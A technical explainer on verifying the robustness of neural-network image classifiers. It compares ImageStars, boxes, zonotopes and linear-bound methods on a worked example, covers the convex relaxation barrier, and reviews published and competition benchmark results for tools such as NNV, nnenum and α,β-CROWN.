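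Sampling also has an advantage over the exact methods because its outputs can come from the deployed program on its own hardware, so they include its rounding errors. But it doesn't yet offer checkable proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that certificates for probabilistic results would require formal libraries for probability theory, whereas Marabou's proofs need little more than Farkas' lemma and a tree of cases.

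## Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds compared with ImageStars

The main alternatives to ImageStars keep less information about unstable neurons, which makes them faster but usually less precise. The running example shows the difference. Its margin is r₁ − r₂ + 0.25, where r₁ = ReLU(1 + α), r₂ = ReLU(α) and −2 ≤ α ≤ 2, and its true minimum is 0.25. To bound this margin from below, a verifier needs a lower bound on r₁ and an upper bound on r₂.

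### Boxes

A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each number in the array. To pass a box through a convolution, the verifier runs the layer on the midpoints of the ranges, then on the half-widths, using the absolute values of the weights and no bias for the second run. A ReLU layer turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Propagating a box through the network takes about as much work as running the network on two images, however many pixels vary. After VGG16's first convolution, a box takes 51 MB in double precision, compared with 3.87 TB for an ImageStar in which every input value varies.

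But a box discards every relationship between the numbers. In the example, its lower bound on the margin is 0 − 2 + 0.25 = −1.75, the same bound we got by comparing the ranges of the logits.

Boxes are still useful for training, which has to compute bounds at every step. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with interval bounds and achieved the best verified accuracy of the time. These bounds are often loose on networks trained in other ways, but training with them can produce a network on which they work well.

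### Zonotopes

A zonotope, whose coefficients range independently over [−1, 1], passes through affine layers exactly, as an ImageStar does. At an unstable neuron with input x, DeepZ encloses the ReLU graph in a parallelogram. Both its limits have the slope s = u/(u − l):

sx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ s(x − l).

Each unstable neuron adds one generator to the zonotope to cover the gap between these limits (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*). An earlier zonotope verifier, AI², used a looser rule.

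In the example, the slopes are 0.75 for r₁ and 0.5 for r₂. Writing α = 2e₀, the margin becomes

0.875 + 0.5e₀ + 0.375e₁ − 0.5e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the new coefficients. Its minimum is 0.875 − 1.375 = −0.5. The bound is too low partly because the parallelogram allows r₁ to be negative. A zonotope needs as much memory for its generators as an ImageStar with the same number of them, but it has no constraint matrix.

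A zonotope also can't store the inequality that a split introduces, so verifiers based on zonotopes need other ways to use it. According to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected, CORA splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly computes a smaller set that still contains every unsafe input. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotope, and splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLU neurons of larger ones.

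The second network from the previous section, which has −0.1 in place of 0.25, illustrates how such shrinking can work. It misclassifies the images with α below −0.9. The zonotope limits prove that the margin is positive for α above 1.4, so the verifier can discard those images and recompute the limits on [−2, 1.4]. Further rounds lower the upper end of the interval to 0.74, 0.014 and −0.785, where it stops shrinking. The remaining interval contains all the counterexamples and a few correctly classified images.

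### Linear bounds propagated backwards

DeepPoly and CROWN store one linear lower limit and one linear upper limit for each neuron, in terms of the layer before. To bound a margin, they work backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs.
2. Substitute the lower limit for each output with a positive weight, and the upper limit for each output with a negative weight.
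3. Substitute the formulas of the preceding affine layer, which are exact.
4. Repeat for the earlier layers until only the input pixels remain.
5. Find the minimum of this linear function over the disturbance set.

If every pixel can vary by up to ε, the function's minimum is its value on the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

The upper limit for an unstable neuron is the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. The lower limit is ax, where any slope a between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly chooses whichever of 0 and 1 gives the smaller area between the limits, so it uses 1 when u is greater than −l. Tran and colleagues note that the star method keeps both lower limits, 0 and x, while DeepPoly keeps only one to stop the description from growing.

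For r₁ the range is [−1, 3], so DeepPoly sets a = 1. The margin is then at least

(1 + α) − (1 + 0.5α) + 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.5α,

whose minimum is −0.75.

The verifier also needs the bounds l and u for every neuron in the earlier layers. Each layer requires its own pass back to the input, so Salman and colleagues describe the running time as quadratic in the number of layers. But the method needs no LP solver and doesn't add a generator for each unstable neuron.

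Working backwards does not by itself change the bounds. Salman and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin, which also propagates linear bounds, gives the same bounds as DeepZ because both use parallel upper and lower limits. DeepPoly and CROWN also give identical bounds.

### Five bounds on one margin

With a lower limit of a(1 + α) on r₁ and an upper limit of 1 + 0.5α on r₂, the margin is at least

(a − 0.75) + (a − 0.5)α.

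The minimum of this expression over −2 ≤ α ≤ 2 is a − 0.75 − 2|a − 0.5|. The zonotope uses a = 0.75, DeepPoly uses a = 1, and the box uses a = 0 with a constant upper limit of 2 on r₂.

| Method | Lower limit on r₁ | Upper limit on r₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 2 | −1.75 |
| DeepPoly | 1 + α | 1 + 0.5α | −0.75 |
| Zonotope | 0.75(1 + α) | 1 + 0.5α | −0.5 |
| ImageStar with an LP | both 0 and 1 + α | 1 + 0.5α | −0.25 |
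| Exact analysis | exact | exact | 0.25 |

The choice a = 0.5 also gives −0.25, because the term with α disappears. Tuned linear bounds can therefore match the LP bound without solving an LP. Lowering a from DeepPoly's value of 1 raises the bound by 0.1 for every 0.1 decrease until a reaches 0.5, so gradient ascent finds this value easily. α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN, tunes the slopes this way. The α in its name refers to these slopes, not to the predicate variables.

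The match with the LP follows from duality, which applies to every linear program of this kind. Each candidate solution to the dual problem includes a choice of slopes and gives a valid lower bound on the LP's minimum. Salman and colleagues prove that the best of these bounds equals that minimum.

Although the zonotope beats DeepPoly here, the order can easily reverse. Suppose the margin is r₁ − 2r₂ + 1.25, whose true minimum is also 0.25. DeepPoly's lower bound is then

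(1 + α) − 2(1 + 0.5α) + 1.25 = 0.25,

which is exact, while the zonotope gives −0.5. Salman and colleagues report that DeepPoly and CROWN generally give tighter results than DeepZ. One reason is that the area between DeepPoly's limits is never larger than the zonotope's. For r₁ the areas are 2 and 3. But a smaller area at one neuron doesn't guarantee a better margin, as the first example shows.

Sometimes even the box gives the tightest bound. If the margin is r₁ + 0.25, the box gives the exact minimum of 0.25, while the zonotope gives −0.5 and DeepPoly gives −0.75. Since all of these bounds are sound, a verifier can compute several and keep the highest.

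### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes can improve on −0.25 in the running example. Each neuron's triangle is the smallest convex set that encloses that neuron, so any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set must include the false point r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0.5 at α = −1.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier and show that it applies to boxes, zonotopes, DeepPoly, CROWN and the corresponding dual methods. The over-approximate ImageStar method reaches the barrier on ReLU layers if it uses LPs to find every neuron's range, because it then uses the tightest possible triangle for each one. It can't get past the barrier without splitting or adding other constraints.

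To find out how much the barrier matters, Salman and colleagues solved the LPs for every neuron in many networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a faster method based on linear bounds, an attack, and an exact solver with a time limit of one hour. The table gives their results for three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns are upper limits on the share of test images that have a misclassified image within distance ε:

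| Training | ε | Attack succeeds | Exact solver | LP for every neuron | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained against attacks, solving all the LPs lowers the limit by about 10 percentage points, but a gap of at least 27 points remains between the LP limit and the true share. The gap could be larger because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. For the network trained for provable robustness, the LP limit is within three points of the true share.

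Salman and colleagues also measured the largest disturbance that each method could prove harmless, including on convolutional networks. On MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, the smallest disturbance that produced a successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proved one. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. This gap includes both the verifier's error and any failure of the attack to find a smaller disturbance, so the barrier may not account for all of it.

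### Getting past the barrier

One way to overcome the barrier is to add constraints that link several neurons. In the example, 1 + α is always greater than α, and ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so r₁ ≥ r₂. With this inequality, the minimum margin becomes 0.25 and the proof succeeds without a split. An ImageStar can store the inequality as one more row of its constraint matrix.

Choosing which constraints to add is difficult. A layer with 10,000 unstable neurons has about 50 million pairs of them, and a constraint for every pair would make the LP far too large. α,β-CROWN looks for cutting planes, which are inequalities that every true output satisfies but some points of the relaxed set violate.

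*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the barrier, still handling one neuron at a time but considering each of the neuron's inputs separately. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The triangle's upper limit is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, although the true output is 0. The output can never exceed x₁ or x₂, so both are valid upper limits, and the limit x₂ = 0 rules out the false value. Using inequalities of this kind, the paper's fast propagation algorithm outperformed the strongest method that the barrier allows.

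Branching can also overcome the barrier, because fixing a neuron's sign removes its relaxation. α,β-CROWN adds each sign condition to its linear bounds with a multiplier, the β in its name. But this may not be enough if the verifier keeps the old ranges for the other neurons. Suppose it splits the first neuron of the example but still uses the upper limit 1 + 0.5α for r₂. The best lower bound is then −0.25 on both pieces, no better than before.

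Recomputing the second neuron's range after the split, as in the earlier branch-and-bound example, gives the exact minimum, 0.25. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which discards the parts of each subproblem that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges of intermediate neurons.

Semidefinite relaxations, which replace the LP with a more general kind of convex problem, can also account for interactions between neurons. However, Salman and colleagues note that the LP can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

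### Curved and non-convex zonotopes

A constrained zonotope adds linear equations between the coefficients of a zonotope. This lets it represent any bounded ImageStar, since an equation with an extra coefficient can replace an inequality. For example, if α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1, the condition α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 is equivalent to

α₁ + α₂ = −0.5 + 1.5e, with −1 ≤ e ≤ 1.

Constrained zonotopes therefore offer the same precision as ImageStars in convolutional and ReLU layers, but exact ranges require LPs again.

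A hybrid zonotope also has coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) explains that a set is a hybrid zonotope exactly when it is a union of finitely many constrained zonotopes. One two-valued coefficient can record which side of zero an unstable neuron's input is on. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore represent an exact output set that would take many ImageStars, and its representation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But finding a minimum margin then requires solving a mixed-integer program, a linear program with some yes-or-no variables, and in the worst case the solver has to consider exponentially many combinations of their values.

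*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* reduces this work by using a triangle relaxation for unstable neurons with lopsided ranges and treating only the other unstable neurons exactly. A range counts as lopsided if the ratio of its smaller side to its larger side is below a threshold γ. In the example, this ratio is 1/3 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, so with γ = 0.5 the method relaxes the first and treats the second exactly. This is enough to prove the minimum margin of 0.25 with one two-valued coefficient. The method can also handle max pooling exactly.

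Second, the method removes neurons that have little effect on the next layer and adds an interval to cover the error. It measures a neuron's effect by multiplying the width of its output range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. On a CIFAR-10 network with every pixel disturbed by up to 0.01, this reduced 62,464 neurons to 3,812. Many of those removed probably always output 0 on the set, so removing them would lose no precision. The analysis took 3.19 seconds on average, but the paper does not report the share of CIFAR-10 images proved robust, so it is unclear how much precision the method lost. On a small MNIST network with the largest disturbance, the method proved 69.2 per cent of cases, compared with 67.9 for α-CROWN without branching, and took about three times as long.

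Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of the coefficients, so they can have curved sides. In the example, r₂ never exceeds the parabola (α + 2)²/8, and r₁ is never below (1 + α)(2 + α)/4. With these limits, the margin is at least

0.125 + (α + 1)²/8,

which is always positive. This proves robustness without a split or a joint constraint. The barrier doesn't apply because the limits don't enclose each neuron in a convex set. However, minimising a polynomial in many variables is hard, and a quick method that bounds each term separately may lose the advantage. Expanding the expression gives 0.25 + 0.25α + 0.125α², and bounding these terms separately gives −0.25 again.

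Products are also useful when both the weights and the inputs vary, a case that an ImageStar can't represent exactly. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied networks built as analog circuits, whose weights depend on small manufacturing variations. They modelled each weight as a cubic polynomial in two manufacturing parameters, plus a small error term, and used CORA to propagate the resulting sets. For a small convolutional MNIST network, propagation took 3.37 seconds per image, while 1,000 circuit simulations took more than 23 hours.

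The computed sets contained 99.51 per cent of the simulated outputs. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues chose parameter ranges to cover about 99 per cent of circuits, so the result is close to what they intended but is not a guarantee for every circuit. They could verify the correct class for only 28 of 100 images, although the network classified 93 correctly without variations.

### Polytopes stored by their faces

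Yang and colleagues describe a set by its corners and a list of which faces contain which others. A tetrahedron, for example, has 15 faces, counting its four corners, six edges, four triangles and the solid itself. An affine layer only moves the corners, so the verifier applies the layer to each corner and keeps the list.

At an unstable neuron, the verifier finds the edges with one positive and one negative end and creates a new corner where each edge crosses zero. It then builds the new higher-dimensional faces from the faces that the cut passes through. If the cut separates one corner of a tetrahedron from the other three, it crosses three edges and creates a new triangle that belongs to both pieces. These steps are exact and require no LP.

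The verifier can also trace an unsafe output set back to the images that produce it, showing which pixels and pixel ranges cause the error. But the number of faces limits the method to disturbances with few independent directions. A box in which 15 pixels vary has 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, faces of all dimensions. A convolution would have to process the box's 32,768 corners as images, compared with 16 for an ImageStar.

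Yang and colleagues therefore also offer a faster mode that considers only selected neurons in each layer and computes only part of the reachable set. They used this mode on VGG16. Any unsafe output it finds is real, but finding none does not show that the rest of the set is safe.

### When each representation has the advantage

ImageStars are most useful when the disturbance has few generators and an approximate answer isn't enough. For the second network in the example, a search based on linear bounds can stop as soon as it finds one misclassified image, whereas exact ImageStar analysis finds all of them. Tran and colleagues argue that exact analysis remains essential because it shows how much error an over-approximation introduces.

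Linear bounds have the advantage when hundreds or thousands of pixels vary independently. The verifier doesn't have to store a generator for each pixel, and it can use a GPU efficiently. If the first bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN can tune them, add cutting planes or split neurons. For small networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

A verifier can also combine these representations. According to Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum uses zonotopes and single linear limits alongside its star sets.

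## What has been measured on image classifiers

Tran and colleagues made the first measurements of ImageStars on image classifiers in the 2020 paper that introduced them. They trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network on MNIST, with accuracies of 98, 99.7 and 99.9 per cent. They then took 100 digits that the networks classified correctly, applied the darkening attack described earlier, and counted how many of the resulting sets each method could prove robust. The nine settings per network combined three values of d, which sets how many pixels the attack darkens, with three values of δ, which sets how far each of those pixels can vary.

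### Three MNIST networks

With d = 240, the attack darkened 25 pixels on average. The table compares the over-approximate ImageStar method with a version of DeepPoly at the smallest and largest values of δ. The times are for all 100 images.

| Network | δ | Proved by ImageStar | Proved by DeepPoly | ImageStar time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 73 | 72 | 26 s | 18 s |
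| Small | 0.015 | 71 | 65 | 119 s | 54 s |
| Medium | 0.005 | 90 | 69 | 103 s | 302 s |
| Medium | 0.015 | 88 | 38 | 2,462 s | 3,148 s |
| Large | 0.005 | 99 | 81 | 123 s | 1,872 s |
| Large | 0.015 | 99 | out of memory | 1,523 s | out of memory |

The ImageStar method verified at least as many sets as DeepPoly in every setting, and the gap was widest on the medium network. When δ was tripled on that network, the ImageStar method verified two fewer sets and DeepPoly verified 31 fewer. DeepPoly was faster on the small network and slower on the other two.

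Darkening more pixels didn't always make the proof harder. On the large network with δ = 0.015, ImageStars proved 99 sets with 15 darkened pixels, 100 with 21 and 99 with 25. A larger δ only adds images to a set, but a lower d, which darkens more pixels, replaces the set with a different one because every attacked pixel has to become almost black. A digit with 21 blackened pixels isn't in the set for 15, so a network can pass the test with 21 pixels and still fail the one with 15.

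A zonotope method proved none of the sets robust. In one example, a digit 0 with δ = 0.05, it took 93 seconds and produced output ranges too wide to be useful. The ImageStar method proved the same case in 0.74 seconds, and DeepPoly in 0.3 seconds. Tran and colleagues attributed the zonotope method's poor results to the many new variables it introduces, which increase the running time and the error.

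### How strong the rivals were

These results come from versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly that Tran and colleagues wrote inside NNV, not from the original programs. There are signs that these versions performed worse than the originals would have.

On the large network with 15 darkened pixels, NNV's version of DeepPoly took 917 seconds at δ = 0.005 and 5,221 seconds at δ = 0.01, and it ran out of memory at δ = 0.015. A verifier based on linear bounds shouldn't behave this way, since its memory use depends mainly on the network. NNV's version probably adds a variable for each unstable neuron, as a star does. The paper reports that ImageStars were on average 16.65 times as fast on the large network, but this average covers only the five settings in which NNV's DeepPoly finished. It may not show how ImageStars compare with the original program.

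The appendix does include a comparison with the original DeepZ code, on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two max pooling layers. The test applied the CIFAR-10 version of the brightening attack to the 48 images that the network classified correctly:

| δ | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by ImageStar | DeepZ time | ImageStar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 s | 78 s |
| 0.008 | 46 | 47 | 122 s | 155 s |
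| 0.01 | 46 | 47 | 123 s | 154 s |
| 0.012 | 44 | 46 | 130 s | 454 s |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 s | 468 s |

The zonotope method had verified no MNIST images, but on colour images it verified at most two fewer than the ImageStar method and was more than three times as fast at the largest disturbance. At that disturbance, DeepZ took 2.7 seconds per colour image, whereas NNV's own zonotope method had taken 93 seconds for one MNIST digit.

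The networks and attacks differ, so this doesn't prove that NNV's zonotope code was at fault. Each method also proved over 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 sets, which left little room for a difference. But the CIFAR-10 test is the paper's only comparison with a rival's own program, and it supports a much weaker claim than the MNIST tables do. ImageStars were slightly more precise on one network and faster only at the smallest disturbance.

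### VGG16 and VGG19

Tran and colleagues tested the two large networks with the 20 bell pepper images and the very short line segments described earlier. They used three starting points (96, 97 and 98 per cent of the way to a successful attack) and two segment lengths for each network, which gave 12 settings.

ImageStars and NNV's DeepPoly verified the same number of images in all 12 settings. They verified 17 of the 20 images for VGG16 in every setting. For VGG19, they verified all 20 at 96 and 97 per cent, and 19 at 98 per cent. Both methods took between 314 and 328 seconds in ten of the settings. DeepPoly was slower in the other two, and the larger difference was 885 seconds for DeepPoly against 339 for ImageStars.

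Two methods that differed by 50 images on MNIST agree here because the sets are so small. Few neurons can change sign along such a short segment, so there is almost nothing to over-approximate and a method's precision hardly matters. The experiment therefore can't show which verifier is better.

A separate test compared exact and over-approximate ImageStar analysis on a single bell pepper image. It covered 24 cases, using six positions between 50 and 98.999 per cent of the attack with both segment lengths and both networks. Both analyses proved robustness in 20 cases, made up of all 12 for VGG16 and the eight for VGG19 at positions up to 97 per cent. In the other four, with VGG19 at 98 and 98.999 per cent, exact analysis showed that the network was not robust, while the over-approximation returned "unknown".

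Exact analysis usually took slightly longer, but in the worst case it took 1,770 seconds compared with 197. In one case it was faster, at 175 seconds compared with 201, which can happen when few splits occur. The four unknown cases may not have needed exact analysis, because each segment is so short that running VGG19 on a few of its images would probably have found an error.

### Whether deeper networks are more robust

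Tran and colleagues remark that deep networks seem more robust than shallow ones in these results. On MNIST, for example, with 25 darkened pixels and δ = 0.015, the number of sets proved robust rises from 71 for the small network to 88 for the medium and 99 for the large. Larger networks are often harder to verify, so the verifier alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

But the comparison includes only three networks, which also differ in accuracy and size. The small network makes more mistakes on unmodified digits, so it may have learned the task less well. A fair test of depth would require training many networks of different depths to similar accuracy.

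The VGG results are weaker evidence. At 96 per cent of the attack, VGG19 has three more proved images than VGG16. That difference could be chance, since three images that were each equally likely to favour either network would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. The networks are also hard to compare at the same percentage. If each had its own attack, 96 per cent of it may be a larger change for one network than for the other. If both faced the same attack, it targeted only one of them.

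In the single-image test, the deeper network, VGG19, failed at 98 per cent of the attack, while VGG16 stayed correct at 98.999 per cent. The paper therefore gives no good reason to expect a deeper network to be more robust.

### Changes to individual pixels

In 2021, Yang and colleagues analysed changes to individual pixels, which are easier to interpret than positions along an attack. They ran their exact method on a CIFAR-10 network, and their faster, partial mode on a CIFAR-10 network and on VGG16. Because they analysed VGG16 only in the partial mode, those results don't prove that it is robust.

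### NNV in 2026

NNV3, the newest version of NNV, still has difficulty with standard convolutional benchmarks. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on 30 questions from OVAL21, a benchmark from the 2021 verification competition, with a limit of 900 seconds each. Using a single over-approximate star, it proved none of them, found violations in 10, returned "unknown" for 14 and ran out of time on 6.

The AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, used interval bounds on the same questions and also proved nothing. It found nine violations and took 0.28 seconds per question on average. On OVAL21, the star method therefore found one more violation than interval bounds and no additional proofs, though it needed far more computation. This result applies to a single relaxed star, and a method that also split neurons could do better.

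A small residual network on MNIST was much easier. Both NNV3 and the MathWorks library, this time using DeepPoly, proved all 25 test images robust in every setting. Only the running times differ:

| Largest change per pixel | NNV3 | MathWorks library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |
| 2 grey levels | 8.8 s | 10.3 s |
| 4 grey levels | 13.9 s | 10.3 s |
| 8 grey levels | 34.9 s | 10.4 s |

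Even with a relaxed star, NNV3's time grew almost sixfold, while the time for linear bounds stayed the same. The 2020 comparison with a different program, DeepZ, showed the same pattern on a different network.

NNV3 also handles kinds of disturbance that few other tools support. On four-frame MNIST videos, it proved 7 of 10 robust when every pixel in every frame could change by up to 3 grey levels, and left the other three undecided. It proved the same number robust when the limit was 1 or 2 levels.

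Tumlin and colleagues also tested ModelStar, NNV's extension for varying weights. They let one layer's weights vary by as much as 8-bit storage would change them. ModelStar proved the classification of 69 out of 100 MNIST images, compared with 13 for an earlier method, Certificated-Robust. The network was fully connected, so the test didn't measure how ModelStar performs on convolutional classifiers.

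### The annual competition

The verification competition compares tools more independently than a tool's own paper does, because the organisers run every program themselves on machines of equal cost. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first again. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck was second, followed by PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. The other star-based tool from the previous year, nnenum, fell from sixth to eleventh out of 13.

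The university group behind nnenum recently built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Like nnenum, Vibecheck uses star sets, but it also uses zonotopes, tuned linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based search that splits neurons. We therefore can't tell from its success how much the star sets contribute.

Another newcomer, SuperSimple, came ninth with deliberately basic methods. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries linear bounds, and stops if they fail. It ranked above nnenum, which can find exact answers, but SuperSimple entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered only 12 of the 24 in the regular track.

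To see how much such choices matter, it helps to look at how the scores work. On each benchmark, a tool's score is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, and the total is the sum over all benchmarks. A tool that skips a benchmark gets 0 for it. Kaulen and colleagues report these totals for the 16 regular benchmarks of 2025:

| Tool | Total score | Benchmarks entered | Average per benchmark entered |
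|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 16 | 97.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 16 | 89.4 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 15 | 81.9 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 70.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 53.1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 67.3 |

NNV finished ahead of nnenum because it was entered in more benchmarks. On the 11 benchmarks that included both tools, nnenum scored 740 and NNV 596. The averages have the opposite bias, because leaving a tool out of benchmarks it would do badly on raises its average, and nnenum was not entered in two of the hardest image benchmarks.

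The totals also give every benchmark the same weight. A benchmark on the safety of control systems has 12 questions and one on sentence classification has 1,080, so each question in the first counts 90 times as much as one in the second. Fewer than half of the 16 benchmarks concern image classification. Others involve aircraft controllers, database systems and the wear of machine parts, so a total is a poor guide to how well a tool would do on photographs.

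The totals also can't be used to compare set representations, because differences in programming, search order and settings can affect them more than the choice of set. NNV and nnenum both use star sets, yet on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks nnenum solved all 186 verification problems and NNV solved 110.

### Image benchmarks in the competition

The benchmark closest to the 2020 experiments is VGGNET16. Its 18 questions about VGG16 range from a disturbance of one pixel to one of all 150,528 input values. The time limits total six hours, an average of 20 minutes per question. The table gives the 2025 results on this and four other image benchmarks. Each entry gives the number of proofs, then the number of violations found. A dash means that the tool has no result on that benchmark.

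| Benchmark | Questions | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNET16 | 18 | 17 + 1 | – | 13 + 1 | – | 14 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 + 29 | 87 + 25 | 61 + 25 | 0 + 10 | – | 190 + 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 + 38 | 116 + 37 | 68 + 35 | 0 + 5 | – | 0 + 1 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 94 + 5 | 94 + 5 | 97 + 3 | 92 + 5 | 50 + 1 | 93 + 2 |
| CORA's benchmark | 180 | 22 + 131 | 21 + 131 | 20 + 128 | 19 + 124 | 19 + 4 | 19 + 57 |

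On VGGNET16, α,β-CROWN settled every question. The 14 proofs by nnenum are better evidence that a tool using ImageStars can verify VGG16 than anything in the 2020 paper, because these disturbances let pixels vary independently instead of along one tiny segment. But nnenum also uses zonotopes and linear bounds, which may account for much of the verification when many pixels varied. NNV, which relies more heavily on stars, completed no proofs. The totals above exclude these results because VGGNET16 joined the regular track only in 2026.

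The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks with 17 or 19 convolutional layers, with a limit of 100 seconds per question. Although both benchmarks leave out the easiest questions, α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the questions on CIFAR-100 and 87.5% on TinyImageNet.

### NNV's result on CIFAR-100

NNV's 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 can't all be sound. α,β-CROWN received credit for violations on 29 of the same 200 questions, so the two tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 of them (190 + 29 − 200). This matches the 19 NNV proofs that counted as wrong under the tolerance described earlier. With that tolerance, NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0, and nnenum overtook it in the overall ranking.

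It is also unclear which method produced NNV's CIFAR-100 proofs. They probably came from the sampling mode, which NNV's entry included, and in that case their guarantees are only probabilistic. NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, where the networks are similar to those for CIFAR-100. On an object detector benchmark, it claimed 71 of 72 proofs, ten more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs probably came from sampling too, since Tumlin and colleagues later used the sampling mode on questions about a detector of this kind.

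One tool's results can also change the scores of the others. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 when measured against NNV's 190 proofs. After the 19 penalties removed NNV from the top, α,β-CROWN scored 100 with the same answers.

NeuralSAT also lost 600 points for four wrong results. It had earned 1,120 points by settling 112 CIFAR-100 questions correctly, but the penalty put it behind PyRAT, which settled only 86.

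Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that earlier rules could award points for contradictory answers. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that fails only by a small numerical error still earns points, but it no longer makes an opposing proof count as wrong.

### Proofs and counterexamples

The CORA team's benchmark shows how much a score can depend on finding counterexamples. It uses fully connected networks trained on digits, house numbers and small colour images, with an average limit of 30 seconds per question. The six tools in the table all proved a similar number of cases, between 19 and 22, but the number of counterexamples they found ranged from 4 for nnenum to 131 for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. nnenum therefore scored 15 out of 100, though it would have scored 86 if only proofs had counted.

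A weak search for counterexamples is much easier to fix than a loose over-approximation, because any verifier can run an existing attack program first. The low score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how well star sets work.

On MetaRoom, NNV proved 93 of 100 cases, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. The networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and the disturbance comes from a tiny camera movement, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Each case gives a range for every pixel that covers the resulting images, so the verifier doesn't have to model the camera. The narrow ranges probably explain why most tools did well, though nnenum proved only 50 cases.

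The star-based tools still cannot verify some image classifiers. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and use a mechanism called attention, which NNV3 does not support. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties of two small transformers, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1, only α,β-CROWN obtained any results. For disturbances of 1 to 15 grey levels, it found violations in 43 of 45 cases and did not prove robustness in the other two.
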